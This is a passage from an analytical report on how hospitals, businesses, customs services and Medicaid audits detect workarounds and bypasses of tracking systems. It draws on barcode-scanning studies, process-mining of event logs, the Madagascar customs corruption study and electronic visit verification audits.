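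Many of the problems began during the previous shift. A medicine was missing from the drawer for 80 patients, a medicine had no barcode label for 70, and the drawer held the wrong dose for 30. Nurses ran back and forth to a distant medicine room to fix these problems, and 25 patients missed a dose. Missing medicines both disrupted scanning and led directly to omitted doses, so a common cause of this kind could explain part of the association found in the Dutch research.

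The study also provides direct evidence that scanning protects patients. For 11 of the 213 patients (5%), the scan stopped a nurse from giving a medicine that a colleague had dispensed wrongly, such as an extended-release tablet in place of an ordinary one. In another case, an observer had to stop a nurse who was about to give a look-alike medicine. Mulac and colleagues did not measure harm, so it is unknown whether the 11 wrong medicines would have harmed the patients.

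Some nurses told the observers that they were using the scanner because someone was watching, so the 71% is probably too high for ordinary practice. The observers' presence did not affect the faults in the drawers, because staff had usually filled the drawers on an earlier shift, before the observers arrived. Inspecting finished work in this way can sometimes show what people do when unobserved. The hospital had no easier way to find out, because its barcode system offered neither override logs nor scanning statistics.

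Mulac and colleagues found that nurses departed from hospital policy in scanning tasks for 66% of patients during dispensing and 71% during administration. The dispensing figure is not comparable with the 66% from the Netherlands, because the Dutch study counted individual administrations and the Norwegian one counted patients. A nurse who gives one patient ten medicines has ten opportunities to depart from policy.

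### Whether the workaround protects the patient

Nurses say they work around the system for the patient's sake when it fails. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2025) took this explanation seriously in *I know I shouldn't but …*. They observed all or part of 91 shifts on six wards in two Australian hospitals, interviewed 46 people and held seven focus groups, with 113 participants altogether. They studied electronic medication systems in general, not barcode scanning in particular. They mapped the prescribed steps at each hospital, watched for departures and asked nurses to explain them.

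Most participants reported feeling torn because they thought workarounds were necessary but disliked breaking policy and wanted to be good nurses. They described workarounds both as a sign of an expert who pays attention to the patient and as unsafe for patients and nurses. Some denied using or tolerating workarounds that the observers saw routinely. They may have been hiding these workarounds, but Debono and colleagues also suggest that nurses who are used to solving problems alone may not think of their solutions as workarounds. In either case, a study that relied on interviews would have undercounted workarounds.

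The nurses' argument is convincing in some situations. A patient may need a drug before anyone has entered the order, or may be in isolation, where a scanner could carry infection out of the room. But in December 2005, nurses cited a missing order, or a patient who was isolated, off the ward, asleep, agitated or otherwise occupied, for at most 296 of the 31,772 medicine overrides and 808 of the 6,035 patient overrides. For most of the rest, they said that barcodes or equipment did not work. If those explanations are true, they support the nurses' complaint that the system often fails, but they do not show that going ahead without a scan was the safest response.

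Equipment failure does not fully explain workarounds. In *Understanding the facilitators and barriers to barcode medication administration by nursing staff*, Grailey, Hussain and Wylleman (2023) compared hospital wards that had high scanner use with wards that had low use. Nurses on both described the same obstacles, which suggests that team culture influences whether an obstacle leads to a workaround.

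Pharmacists face similar choices when they prepare medicines. *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing* (Laakkonen, Kvarnström and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups held in January 2023 with 14 clinical pharmacists at a children's hospital in Helsinki. Some ampoules there had no barcode, and the box with the barcode sometimes had to stay in the fridge. Staff cut barcodes out of the boxes and kept them in the medicine room to scan during preparation. This keeps the medicine cold and lets the work continue, but the scan then checks only the cut-out barcode and not the medicine itself.

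The pharmacists also described practices that are harder to justify as helping the patient. Staff scanned one ampoule when they had used several, or scanned the ingredients after mixing them. One participant described scanning everything in one room and then preparing the medicine from memory in another, and admitted that scanning this way added little safety. Even a perfect scan would not have confirmed that a child received the right amount, because the barcode identifies the product, not the amount drawn into the syringe. The study's entry rules excluded the hospital's four pharmacy employees who did not use the barcode system at all.

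*Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 qualitative studies from six countries, found in a November 2022 search. Eight reported workarounds, including saving empty vials to scan later, typing a barcode into the computer by hand, and having one nurse give the medicine in an isolation room while another scanned it. The categories closely resemble those of Koppel and colleagues (2008), but this is weak confirmation because that study is one of the eight. The review also found that staff resented managers comparing the scanning performance of nurses and wards, and felt guilt and stigma when they could not complete the procedure, which may explain why a nurse would prefer a false scan to an honest override.

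The nurses' defence justifies giving a medicine without a scan, but not making the record show one. If a wristband is unreadable, the nurse can ask the patient's name, give the dose and enter an override. Scanning a copy of the barcode on the doorjamb does nothing more for the patient, and it hides the broken wristband from whoever could replace it. The London nurses who scanned a sticker and then checked the wristband by hand at least replaced the check they had skipped. No study here measured how often nurses make such a substitute check, or compared their patients with those of nurses who do not. Koppel and colleagues say a workaround may be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, and the evidence does not yet show how common each is.

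### What an observer can miss

Koppel and colleagues watched nurses at two hospitals, Mulac and colleagues on two wards, Debono and colleagues on six, and the Dutch group in four hospitals. These studies show that certain workarounds exist and recur in different countries, but they cover too few sites to establish how common the workarounds are in hospitals generally. Koppel and colleagues also thought their own sites, which were well regarded and had ample IT resources, would not have revealed every problem that other sites face.

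Observers can also overlook a workaround that everyone has come to accept, because they mark it as correct on their checklists. Koppel and colleagues identified workarounds by checking actions against hospital policy, and they note that some actions may have started as workarounds and since become "best practices".

Nurses who know they are being watched will tend to follow the rules more closely, so the observed rates of ordinary shortcuts are more likely to be too low than too high. For theft and other deliberate evasion, the problem is worse. Suppose that a nurse diverts a drug once in every 2,000 doses, at random, and behaves no differently in company. The chance that an observer would see no diversion among 884 doses, the number in the Norwegian study, is

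(1 − 1/2,000)^884 = 0.64,

or 64%. Over the 5,793 Dutch administrations it falls to about 6%, so a large study would probably catch at least one. But a nurse who is stealing can wait until the observer has gone home, and then no number of observed doses is enough.

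## What a system's own records reveal about bypass

The software on a ward keeps recording after an observer goes home. Its records cover every nurse on every night, often for years, and an analyst can search last month's entries without anyone changing how they work.

### Scan rates and their targets

The simplest figure a hospital can get from these records is the scan rate, the share of doses for which a nurse scanned both the patient's wristband and the medicine. The Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) sets a target of 95% for the US hospitals it grades on safety. The target applies only to units that have scanners, so Leapfrog also expects hospitals to install them throughout their medical and surgical wards, intensive care, step-down units, labour and delivery, and the units that care for patients just before and after surgery. Emergency departments and operating rooms are not on that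 list. The software must also include five kinds of decision support, and the hospital must have at least six of the eight practices that Leapfrog recommends for preventing workarounds. This last requirement suggests that workarounds can persist even in a hospital that meets the 95% target.

The share of graded hospitals that met the standard rose from 47% in 2018 to 93% in 2025, according to the Leapfrog Group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*.

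*Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) describes a project that applied the 95% target to each nurse separately. In January, February and March 2024, 58%, 33% and 50% of the unit's nursing staff met it. From April, the unit used staff huddles to explain why scanning was important, posted each person's scan rate publicly and introduced smartphones that could open the health record and scan barcodes. The share of staff who met the target was 52% in April and 48% in May, then 67%, 68%, 67% and 83% from June to September.

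Each of those last four months was better than any of the previous five, so scanning probably increased. But the unit made several changes at about the same time and had no comparison ward, so it is impossible to tell which change worked. The share of staff who meet a target is also a coarse measure, because it rises when a nurse goes from 94% to 95% but not when one goes from 40% to 90%.

The phones and the public list could also have raised the scan rate in different ways. Nurses have one less reason to leave the scanner in the corridor when it is a phone that fits in a pocket. A nurse who is stuck at 93% and named on a public list has a reason to scan the spare barcode on the doorjamb. The project measured only scan rates, which go up in both cases.

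A target for scanning rates can favour a ward that checks fewer patients' identities. Suppose nurses on one ward give 1,000 doses and record scans of both the wristband and the drug for 960 of them, but 80 of those wristband scans are of a copy. The ward reports 96% and meets the target, although the software checked the identity of the patient in the bed for only 880 doses, or 88%. On a second ward, nurses scan 900 of 1,000 doses, always using the wristband on the patient's wrist. That ward reports 90% and misses the target, although the software checked the patient's identity for 20 more doses than on the first ward.

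Even a genuine scan protects the patient only if the nurse acts on the result. Grissinger (2015), in *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology*, analysed 583 reports of errors from Pennsylvania in 2013 and 2014. In one case, a nurse scanned the patient and then the label on a bag instead of the drug. The software warned that the medicine was for someone else, and the nurse overrode the warning. The patient got the right drug and dose only because both patients had the same order. Because of the mistake, a second nurse had to call about a missing dose. A plain count of scans would include the first nurse's dose among the successes.

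Override records can be more informative than scan rates because a reviewer can compare each override with the patient's orders. In another of Grissinger's cases, a pharmacist reading the previous day's overrides found that a nurse had taken warfarin, a blood thinner, from a dispensing cabinet without an order. The nurse had mistaken the figure 2 in a comment for a 2 mg dose. Grissinger also cites a review of 470 overrides by Kester and others, in which 11.7% departed from the written order and staff had not properly documented most of these departures. Reviewing overrides does not detect copied wristbands, and it takes time. At the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, nurses overrode the check on about one medicine in ten.

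### Comparing events with the prescribed process

A scan rate counts each dose separately, so it doesn't show the order in which people did things. Process mining uses that order to reconstruct how work was done from the entries in a computer system. Each entry needs a case number, an activity and a time, and usually also includes the user's name. The software groups the entries by case and sorts them by time to produce a sequence, called a trace, for each purchase, patient or claim. An analyst can then compare each trace with the prescribed process.

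In *Business Process Workarounds*, Outmazgin and Soffer began with six types of workaround that employees had described in interviews and asked which ones a log could reveal. They found recognisable signs of four.

| Workaround | Example | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping steps | Placing an order before requesting approval | An activity appears without the step that should come before it |
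| Changing data after a decision | Correcting a false quantity once a manager has approved it | A change with no return to the approval step |
| Doing someone else's job | The person who wants the goods chooses the supplier | The user is not on the list for that activity |
| Reporting the work afterwards | Ordering goods while approval is pending and entering the steps later | A long delay, then several steps within minutes |
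| Choosing data that lead to an easier path | Splitting a purchase to stay under a price limit | None |
| Inventing a case | Registering a student who has not applied, in order to book an interview | None, unless staff explain the code they use for such cases |

The checks need information from outside the log. To find people doing someone else's job, for example, an analyst needs a list of who should perform each activity. Outmazgin and Soffer advise getting this list from the process manager instead of copying the software's permissions, because an unauthorised person can act only where those permissions are too broad.

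Their example of a purchase request from October 2011 shows how the check for late reporting works.

| Activity | Recorded start | Duration | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create request | 11 October, 12:27 | 9 minutes | Normal |
| Buyer approval | 11 October, 12:36 | 2 hours 52 minutes | Normal |
| Financial approval | 11 October, 15:28 | 6 hours 11 minutes | Normal |
| CEO approval | 11 October, 21:39 | 10 hours 10 minutes | Normal |
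| Director approval | 12 October, 07:49 | 15 days 46 minutes | Unusually long |
| Approve request | 27 October, 08:35 | Under 1 minute | Unusually short |
| Close request | 27 October, 08:35 | Under 1 minute | Unusually short |

The steps appear to be in the right order. For each activity, the analyst sets an upper limit on how long it should take and a lower limit for the least time the work could take. The rule flags a trace when an activity over its upper limit comes immediately before one under its lower limit, as happens here on 27 October. Outmazgin and Soffer think it reasonable to believe that the purchase went ahead before the director agreed, and that somebody entered the last two steps only to complete the record. But the director may have been away for two weeks, after which a clerk quickly completed two formalities. The log is consistent with both explanations, and the quickest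 way to find out which is right would be to ask the supplier when the order arrived.

Small changes would have hidden the same workaround. If the clerk had entered the last two steps on different days, there would have been no burst of activity to flag. If the director had approved promptly, but the buyer had already ordered the goods by phone on the first morning, the trace would have looked normal. It would also have looked normal if somebody had split a larger purchase to avoid a further approval and this request were one half, because each half would have had its own case number and an orderly trace.

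### Five purchasing processes

Outmazgin and Soffer applied the four checks to logs of five purchasing processes in three organisations, covering two years. At an academic organisation, 5.1% of 3,688 purchase requests skipped steps. At a company that sells medical equipment, 75.3% of 21,289 requests skipped steps, and 68.1% showed the delay and burst that suggest late reporting. When three-quarters of requests skip steps in a procedure, the procedure no longer describes how the company buys things, and a flag is weak evidence that anything was wrong with a particular request. The figures for late reporting depend on where the analyst sets the two limits.

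In one purchasing process, a single employee was supposed to give every financial approval, but other people gave 304 of the 3,326. One of them gave 44, scattered across the two years. Approvals given to cover for a colleague's holidays or illness would have clustered in a few short periods, so cover is unlikely to explain all 44, though a colleague could still have given permission on single occasions.

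In another process, staff reopened 660 closed purchase requests, apparently to change the data. They closed 485 of these again without a new approval in the log. Some of the changes may have been honest corrections that a manager approved by phone or email. Outmazgin and Soffer say they could not assess intention from the logs.

Later research has tried to reduce how much an analyst has to know in advance. In *Putting the SWORD to the Test* (2024), van der Waal, van de Weerd, Beerepoot and colleagues tested a method called SWORD, for "semi-automated workaround detection", in two hospital departments and identified 11 types of workaround with limited knowledge of the processes. The method searches event logs for 22 patterns, according to *From automatic workaround detection to process improvement*, which adds a second stage to investigate why people use the workarounds. Such a search can suggest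 where to look on a ward whose procedures nobody has fully written down, but someone still has to decide whether an odd pattern is a workaround. *Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a case study of a smaller company, likewise found that people had to interpret the results, and that incomplete descriptions of the prescribed process hindered detection.

Knowing about a particular trick can also make a hidden workaround visible. An analyst who suspects split purchases can search for requests from the same person to the same supplier, close together in time and each just under the limit. Outmazgin and Soffer thought such searches might help count a known practice but would not find unknown ones. *Detecting the “Split-Cases” Workaround in Event Logs* (2021) addressed the problem by examining behaviour across cases.

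A system's log does not record work that people do elsewhere. For *Workarounds in Retail Work Systems* (2019), van de Weerd, Vollers and colleagues interviewed and observed 12 team managers at a Dutch supermarket chain and identified 29 workarounds. They asked other team managers, through a Facebook group, which of these they used. Of the 292 who replied, 92 solved problems orally instead of through the system. Managers were supposed to write a report after every shift in a dedicated application, but 72 wrote it in Google Drive and 25 in a notebook. Because the report was compulsory, the application's records could show that one was missing, but not that a manager had written it somewhere else.

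Other supermarket workarounds would have left entries that looked normal. 163 managers picked a category at random when a helpdesk form had no suitable one. Another 126 gave authorisation to staff who were not team managers to do team managers' tasks. Comparing users with the permissions in the software would find nothing wrong in those cases. People chose whether to reply, so the numbers confirm that these practices existed beyond the four shops in the study but do not show how common they were across the chain.

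### Random assignment at a port in Madagascar

Purchasing logs are hard to interpret because a delay or a missing step can have many causes. Records are much easier to interpret when a rule assigns work at random, because an analyst can use probability to work out what they should look like. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) used such a rule to detect corruption at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port. Their 2021 working paper of the same title sets out the method and also puts the lost tax at about 3%.

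Taxes collected at the border made up 48% of Madagascar's tax revenue in 2019. The port of Toamasina had about 16 inspectors, each of whom oversaw 1.3% of all the tax collected in the country. Importers' customs brokers file an electronic declaration of each shipment's contents and value. The contractor GasyNet and the customs service's risk unit assess how likely the declaration is to be false. An inspector then checks the documents, and sometimes the cargo, and can raise the declared value, record fraud or impose a penalty.

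The software was supposed to send each new declaration to the logged-in inspector with the fewest waiting declarations. Fast inspectors would therefore receive more work than slow ones, but no broker could predict who would handle a given shipment. The unpredictability matters because a broker who wants to declare a low value needs an inspector who has agreed not to question it.

The most direct test would be to check whether each declaration went to the inspector with the shortest queue. Chalendard and colleagues could not do this, because the software kept no log of who was connected at what time, or of exactly when it assigned each declaration. They relied instead on a consequence of the rule. If an inspector handles 8% of all declarations in a half-year, that inspector should handle about 8% of each broker's declarations as well. They called any surplus the excess interaction share:

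excess share = observed share of the broker's declarations − expected share.

Suppose that a broker files 200 declarations in that half-year. The inspector should receive about 0.08 × 200 = 16 of them. Chance will move the number up or down, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 3.8.

Under the rule, the inspector would have less than a 1% chance of receiving 27 or more declarations. If the records show 36, the inspector's share is 18%, which is 10 percentage points, or more than five standard deviations, above what the rule predicts. Each declaration could look normal, and only the total would be suspicious.

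Toamasina had about 690 pairs of inspectors and brokers in each half-year, so a simple 1% test would flag around seven by chance even if the software followed the rule perfectly. Chalendard and colleagues used a stricter test, which also allowed for uncertainty about each inspector's normal share, and it still flagged 23 pairs on average. Between January 2015 and November 2017, these pairs accounted for 4,661 of 45,058 declarations, or 10.3%. A second method, which allowed for differences between days of the week, gave 10.1%.

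They also ran the test on declarations that nobody had much reason to steer. It flagged none of the declarations for tax-exempt goods and 1% of those from trusted importers whose shipments customs did not inspect. An innocent software fault would probably have affected these declarations too.

### How the steered declarations differed

An unusual pairing does not prove corruption, so Chalendard and colleagues looked at what the declarations contained and how inspectors treated them. The table shows the average difference associated with an excess share of 10 percentage points, as in the example.

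| Feature of the declaration | Difference |
|---|---|
| Risk score, on a scale from 1 to 9 | 0.5 higher |
| Tax rate | 3.1 percentage points higher |
| Declared price, relative to the median for similar goods | 5.9% lower |
| Time the inspector took | 20% shorter, or about four hours |
| Chance that the inspector recorded fraud | 2.8 percentage points lower, against an average of 8% |
| Estimated loss of tax | 3.9% higher |

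The first three differences existed before an inspector opened the file. The last three remain after adjusting for the declaration's risk and for differences between inspectors and between brokers. Inspectors spent less time checking these declarations and found less fraud in them, although riskier declarations should take longer to check and turn up more fraud.

An inspector might go easier on some brokers for innocent reasons, such as familiarity that saves time or a heavy workload that leads to less careful checks. Chalendard and colleagues still found the main pattern when they adjusted for either of these, left out declarations from outside office hours, or excluded the three inspectors with the most suspicious pairings. Familiarity also doesn't explain why the familiar brokers' shipments were riskier to begin with.

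Most of the manipulation seems to have happened in the IT department. The software's first choice of inspector was already suspicious for 9.9% of declarations. The port manager could reassign work when an inspector was absent, and did so for 6% of declarations, which made the pairings more uneven. An external auditor noticed that someone was using the administrator account several times a day, though such accounts are typically used for major changes a few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of IT, who would not normally deal with the public.

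The most corrupt inspectors looked good on ordinary performance figures. Brokers steered some of the most valuable shipments to them, so they collected more tax per declaration than their honest colleagues, even though they let much of the tax due go uncollected. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs* notes that this made them harder to catch. Similarly, managers who watch only a ward's scan rate have no reason to worry when the ward reaches its target by using copied wristbands.

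To estimate the loss, Chalendard and colleagues calculated how much tax inspectors would have collected if they had treated every declaration like those without excess interaction. The suspicious declarations would have brought in 26% more. Across the port, the loss averaged $2.3 million per half-year, or about 3% of the $78.4 million collected. Two inspectors accounted for 55% of the loss in a typical half-year. Nobody observed the bribes, and the estimate depends on the goods' true value, which the researchers estimated from prices reported by the exporting countries.

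The 3% covers only this scheme. An inspector who received a declaration at random could still take a bribe afterwards, and the test would not detect it. If all the inspectors had accepted bribes on the same terms, brokers would have had no reason to choose between them. The shares would then have matched the rule, and the port would have passed the test even though every inspector was taking bribes.

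### After an outside contractor took over

Customs managers acted on an early version of the study. They sanctioned several inspectors, suspended the head of IT and, on 18 November 2017, had GasyNet start assigning declarations at random with its own software. Suspicious pairings fell almost to zero. The sanctions might explain part of the drop, since they came at around the same time.

About four months later, the pairings returned. IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message notifying GasyNet of a new declaration. GasyNet could not assign declarations it never received, so the customs service's own system could again send them to chosen inspectors. In the year after the change, 1,275 of the 17,736 declarations (7.2%) bypassed GasyNet this way. Some of these were probably innocent, because switching off the message affected everyone who filed while it was off.

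The old arrangements seem to have survived the reform. Withheld declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who had already handled too many of the same broker's shipments before November 2017. Relative to similar goods, prices on the withheld declarations averaged about 20% lower than prices on those GasyNet assigned. Chalendard and colleagues estimate that, without the manipulation, withheld declarations in suspicious pairings would have brought in more than twice as much tax and the port's total revenue in this period would have been 2.6% higher, though they describe these estimates as crude. Tax collected per declaration rose in the first few months after the change, but the gain did not last.

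The declarations that GasyNet did assign included hardly any suspicious pairings, apart from a brief rise when inspectors were on strike. The few that arose by chance did not involve riskier goods or faster clearance. This supports the original test, because the signs of corruption disappeared where assignment really was random. Someone who examined only GasyNet's records, which were accurate but incomplete, would therefore have concluded that the reform had worked. GasyNet discovered the gap by comparing its list each day with the customs service's list of cleared declarations.

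People can detect a bypass from a system's own records when it disturbs a pattern they know to expect, such as an even spread of work or an approval before an order. The records don't help when the event is never recorded, as with the withheld declarations, or when a false entry fits the pattern. The night guards who scan twelve photographed barcodes in the office would give themselves away if they scanned them all in one minute, but not if they spread the scans over the night.

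## Audits that compare the tracking record with a second source

GasyNet's daily comparison of two lists is a small example of reconciliation, which auditors use on a much larger scale. Suppose a home-care agency bills for 100 visits, its carers' phones record 90, and 85 visits appear in both records. Then 15 billed visits have no phone record, and five recorded visits have no bill. An auditor who compared only the totals would see a difference of ten, although 20 entries don't match.

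Bills without a recorded visit may include charges for care that nobody gave, while recorded visits without a bill may be unpaid work or may have been entered under the wrong client. An agency that wants more money gains by adding bills, not by omitting them, so auditors of public spending usually start from the payment and look for the visit.

### From the doorstep to the claim

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for personal care, which is help at home with tasks such as eating, dressing and bathing. HHS OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026), an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes the federal rules and how Colorado applies them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires states to verify electronically the type of service, who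 received and provided it, the date, the place, and the times it began and ended. The requirement has covered personal care since January 2020 and home health care since January 2023. Colorado obtained a one-year extension for personal care.

In Colorado, a carer who arrives at a client's home checks in through a mobile app, which records the phone's GPS position, or an automated phone line, which recognises the number. The carer confirms the service, such as bathing the client, but no device detects whether it was done. The system stores the time, and the carer checks out in the same way.

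If the carer has no working phone or forgets to check in or out, the agency employing them can type in the visit afterwards. Its staff select a reason from a list and should add the address in a note, but the software accepts any text in the note.

The agency sends its bill separately. Colorado's payment software then looks for a visit with the same agency, client, type of service and date, and denies claims that lack the necessary record. It does not compare hours. A phone check-in provides at least some evidence from outside the agency's office. But when the agency types in a visit and then bills for it, both records come from the agency, so a match shows only that the agency was consistent.

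### What auditors found in 160 Colorado claims

HHS OIG drew a stratified random sample of 160 claims from about 1.3 million personal care claims for the year to June 2024. The 1.3 million claims totaled $299 million, of which the federal government paid $153 million. For each sampled claim, which could cover several visits, auditors compared the visit records in the state's verification system with timesheets and other documents. They found at least one problem with the visit records for 91 of the 160 claims.

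| Problem with the visit record | Claims affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agency staff typed in at least one visit | 62 | Staff typed in all 185 of one client's visits over a year |
| At least one billed visit was not in the system | 17 | A claim covered 29 days, and the system had visits for six of them |
| The record gave no location | 16 | The note that should have held the address was blank |
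| Nobody had explained a GPS alert | 16 | For one claim, six of eight check-outs took place away from the client's home |

After weighting the sample, HHS OIG estimated that 52% of all the claims had such problems, with a 90% confidence interval of about 45% to 60%.

The 17 claims with missing visits show that when a claim covers several dates, the software does not match every date to a visit before paying. A claim with only a few recorded visits can therefore be paid for many unrecorded ones.

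Some records also looked more complete than they were. For 55 of the claims, the original visit record contained no location, but the state's data warehouse had filled in the client's home address. HHS OIG points out that a carer could call from their own home on an approved mobile phone and still have the client's address attached to the visit. An analyst working only from the warehouse would have no reason to doubt these locations.

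The auditors also compared claims with timesheets. On one claim, an agency billed for 3,876 units of care over eight days, or about 121 hours a day. The timesheets for those days supported about five hours a day. The agency explained that delays in renewing clients' eligibility had lasted from September 2023 to March 2024, and that it had then billed for all the earlier care under dates in March. The amount billed is consistent with this explanation, because at five hours a day it comes to about 193 days of care, which would fit within those seven months. But it does not show that anyone gave the care, and the auditors questioned every unit that the timesheets did not support.

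In another case, the visit records alone gave no sign of a problem. For five days in a row, someone used one carer's login to check in through the app at the client's home, with GPS coordinates confirming the location, but a different carer had signed the timesheets. The agency said that the carer named in the system had car trouble and that a colleague had filled in. If so, somebody at the house was using the absent carer's login, and the system recorded five verified visits by a person who was not there.

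Visit records can also expose a false bill. Colorado paid more for care in Denver County than elsewhere. Auditors found eight claims billed at the Denver rate even though the clients lived outside the county and their carers had checked in and out at locations outside it.

### What the repayment demand covers

HHS OIG asked Colorado to return $8.1 million of federal money. The figure is based on 39 sampled claims with missing background checks, excessive hours, excessive rates or missing care plans, and is not an estimate of the cost of visits that never happened. HHS OIG recommended changes to the system, rather than repayment, for unrecorded and manually entered visits. It set aside a further $45.7 million for federal officials to review because timesheets for clients who hire their own carers did not list the tasks performed.

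*Colorado faces $8M repayment demand after federal Medicaid audit* (Colorado Politics, 2026) quotes state officials as saying that most findings were "isolated documentation issues, not evidence that services were not delivered". HHS OIG replied that, without the documents, the state could not show that it had met the conditions for payment. Both can be right, because missing paperwork can make a payment improper under the rules even if the client received every hour of care.

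Colorado also argued that the sample was unrepresentative, because the state's own data showed that agencies typed in only 19% to 25% of visits, compared with 62 of the 160 claims, or 38%. But the two figures count different things. The state counted visits across all services that require verification, while the auditors counted personal care claims with at least one typed visit. If agencies typed in 20% of visits at random, the chance that a claim with two visits would include at least one typed visit would be

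1 − 0.8² = 0.36,

or 36%, and it would be higher for claims with more visits. The difference is therefore no evidence of a biased sample.

The state's explanation for the missing locations is harder to accept. The state blamed a software fault, since repaired, that kept GPS coordinates from appearing for visits recorded through the mobile app. But according to HHS OIG, 13 of the 16 claims involved visits that were typed in and the other three involved phone calls or another method, none of which a fault in the app would obviously affect.

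### Payments without visits in New York, Ohio and Kansas

New York's figures are far larger. A November 2024 audit by the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, compared Medicaid payments with visit records from January 2021 to March 2023. Bloomberg's *NY State Paid $14.5 Billion for Unverified Home Health Services* (2024) reports that 82 million personal care services, for which Medicaid paid $14.5 billion, had no matching record. Kaiser's *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)* (2025), a lawyer's summary of the audit, adds that Medicaid paid more than $31 billion for personal and home health care in this period, so the $14.5 billion was nearly half of the total. Medicaid paid another $97.6 million for more than 400,000 home health claims without a match.

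The Comptroller also looked for payments that other evidence contradicted. Kaiser reports that $9.7 million, less than a thousandth of the unmatched amount, went on home care for patients who were in hospital at the time. This is much stronger evidence of a wrong payment than a missing match, because a carer cannot look after someone at home who is in hospital. But the hospital check cannot detect an invented visit to a client who was at home.

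Very short visits are more ambiguous. Medicaid pays only for visits of at least eight minutes, and Newsday's *DiNapoli's audit questions billions of dollars in NY's home health care program* mentions a bill of $207 for one second of service. At Newsday's rate of about $20 an hour, $207 would pay for roughly ten hours. The carer may have worked a long shift and checked out by mistake as soon as it began, or may have checked in and out immediately and left. The total for short visits is also uncertain, because Kaiser puts it at $11.6 million and Newsday at $116 million.

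Ohio had spent about $146 million on its electronic verification system since 2016, but the Ohio Auditor of State's *Ohio Department of Medicaid Moving Toward Electronic Verification Requirement* (2024) found that the state had processed more than half of its home health services in 2022 without electronic verification. Ohio had not yet made verification a condition of payment, so agencies had little financial reason to use the system.

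HHS OIG's *Kansas’s Implemented Electronic Visit Verification System Could Be Improved* (2024) found a more basic gap in Kansas, which had a system but did not require carers to record every in-home visit in it. It also found that nothing prevented agencies from submitting claimed visits outside the system. Kansas agreed with all four recommendations, and HHS OIG lists them as implemented and closed in March 2026. Colorado later complained that Kansas had similar problems but did not have to repay anything. HHS OIG answered that it bases each audit's findings on that audit's evidence.

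### Why an unmatched payment does not prove a missing visit

When a payment has no matching visit record, the visit may still have taken place. The carer may have forgotten to check in, or the agency may have recorded the visit in software that never sent the record to the state. Sometimes both records exist but differ in a detail. *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) Usage Compliance Scores* (2023), from the Texas health plan Superior HealthPlan, lists mismatches in the number of units, the date and the type of service as the plan's most common reasons for denying claims. Any of these can come from a clerical error, but they can also come from an agency billing for more hours than the carer worked.

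An audit of matches alone therefore reveals almost nothing about the size of the loss. New York would have lost $290 million if one in 50 of its unmatched dollars paid for care that nobody gave, and $2.9 billion if one in five did. Matched payments could add to either total, since agencies can type in visits that did not happen. To narrow the range, auditors would have to investigate a random sample of the unmatched payments, for example by asking clients who came and when.

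In a letter to CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, New York State (2026) defended its controls and wrote that its health department and Medicaid inspector general use visit data to look for possible fraud. It also cited a federal estimate that 1.43% of the state's Medicaid payments were improper, compared with 5.09% nationally. The state noted that this rate does not necessarily measure fraud. The rate also covers the whole programme, so it does not show what happened during the 82 million unmatched services.

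The state could have done more checking as it went along. According to Newsday, auditors found that the health department's software had a feature that could have flagged signs of waste and fraud, but nobody had switched it on. CDRNYS's *Statement in Response to Claims Regarding Fraud in CDPAP*, from a disability-rights organisation in New York, also blames the health plans and the state for payments that continued while clients were in hospital or after they had died. The organisation argues that weak and poorly implemented electronic verification systems create new opportunities for fraud, though it does not object to electronic verification itself. Blaming the plans and the state seems fair, since they hold the money, but it does not excuse an agency that bills for someone who has died.

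Governments have begun to compare visit records with claims before paying them. New York now requires health plans to report quarterly on how well visits match paid claims. HHAeXchange's *New York EVV Compliance Information Center*, a software vendor's guide to the rule, explains that each visit on a claim must have its own record. This requirement would close the kind of gap that let 23 unrecorded days through in Colorado. In May 2026, WVXU's *Alleged fraud prompts long list of potential changes to Ohio Medicaid* reported that an Ohio bill would require visit records to validate claims and payments, and that the governor planned to require GPS.

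CMS proposed a national version in November 2026. According to Harper's *States would have to check Medicaid home care claims*, states would have to check claims against visit records during prepayment review. The proposal applies only where the state pays providers directly, but CMS asked whether to extend it to managed care, where health plans pay them. States that did not comply with this provision would not lose federal matching money for the services concerned. Checking before payment would save auditors from trying to recover money the state has already spent, but it would also delay pay for honest carers whose phones had failed.

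### What an agency can do to meet a target

When a state checks visit records before paying, agencies that can type in a visit have a stronger reason to do so. Some states therefore limit manual entries and edits. Pennsylvania requires agencies to verify 85% of visits without manual edits. Rhode Island EOHHS (2022), the state's health and human services office, told agencies that CMS expected the number of visits verified without manual intervention to increase every month.

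An agency can meet such a target by replacing broken phones and reminding carers to check in, which is the purpose of the rule. But it can also raise its score without producing better evidence. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 visits, of which phones verify 800 and staff type in 200. Its score is 80%, and it needs 85%.

| What the agency does | Verified without manual edits | Visits recorded | Score |
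|---|---|---|---|
| Has carers call in from elsewhere on approved phones for 50 of the 200 visits | 850 | 1,000 | 85% |
| Leaves 59 of the 200 visits out of the system | 800 | 941 | 85% |
| Has carers check out and in again halfway through 334 verified visits | 1,134 | 1,334 | 85% |

None of these changes provides more evidence that the 200 typed visits took place, and the second removes some records. Leaving visits out costs the agency money if the state refuses to pay for them, but not if a gap like Colorado's allows them to be paid anyway. The first change might be the hardest to detect, because it turns an honest manual entry into a false automatic one.

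A limit also works only if the system marks every edit. Kaiser quotes the New York audit's warning that agencies could adjust records before submitting them, without giving a reason and without the health department's knowledge. Visits edited this way could count as unedited towards an 85% target.

An agency-wide average can also hide a suspicious pattern in one client's visits. An agency with 2,000 visits a year could manually enter all 185 visits to one client, as in the Colorado case, and still verify more than 90% of its visits by phone. Counting manual entries for each client and each carer would reveal such a pattern.

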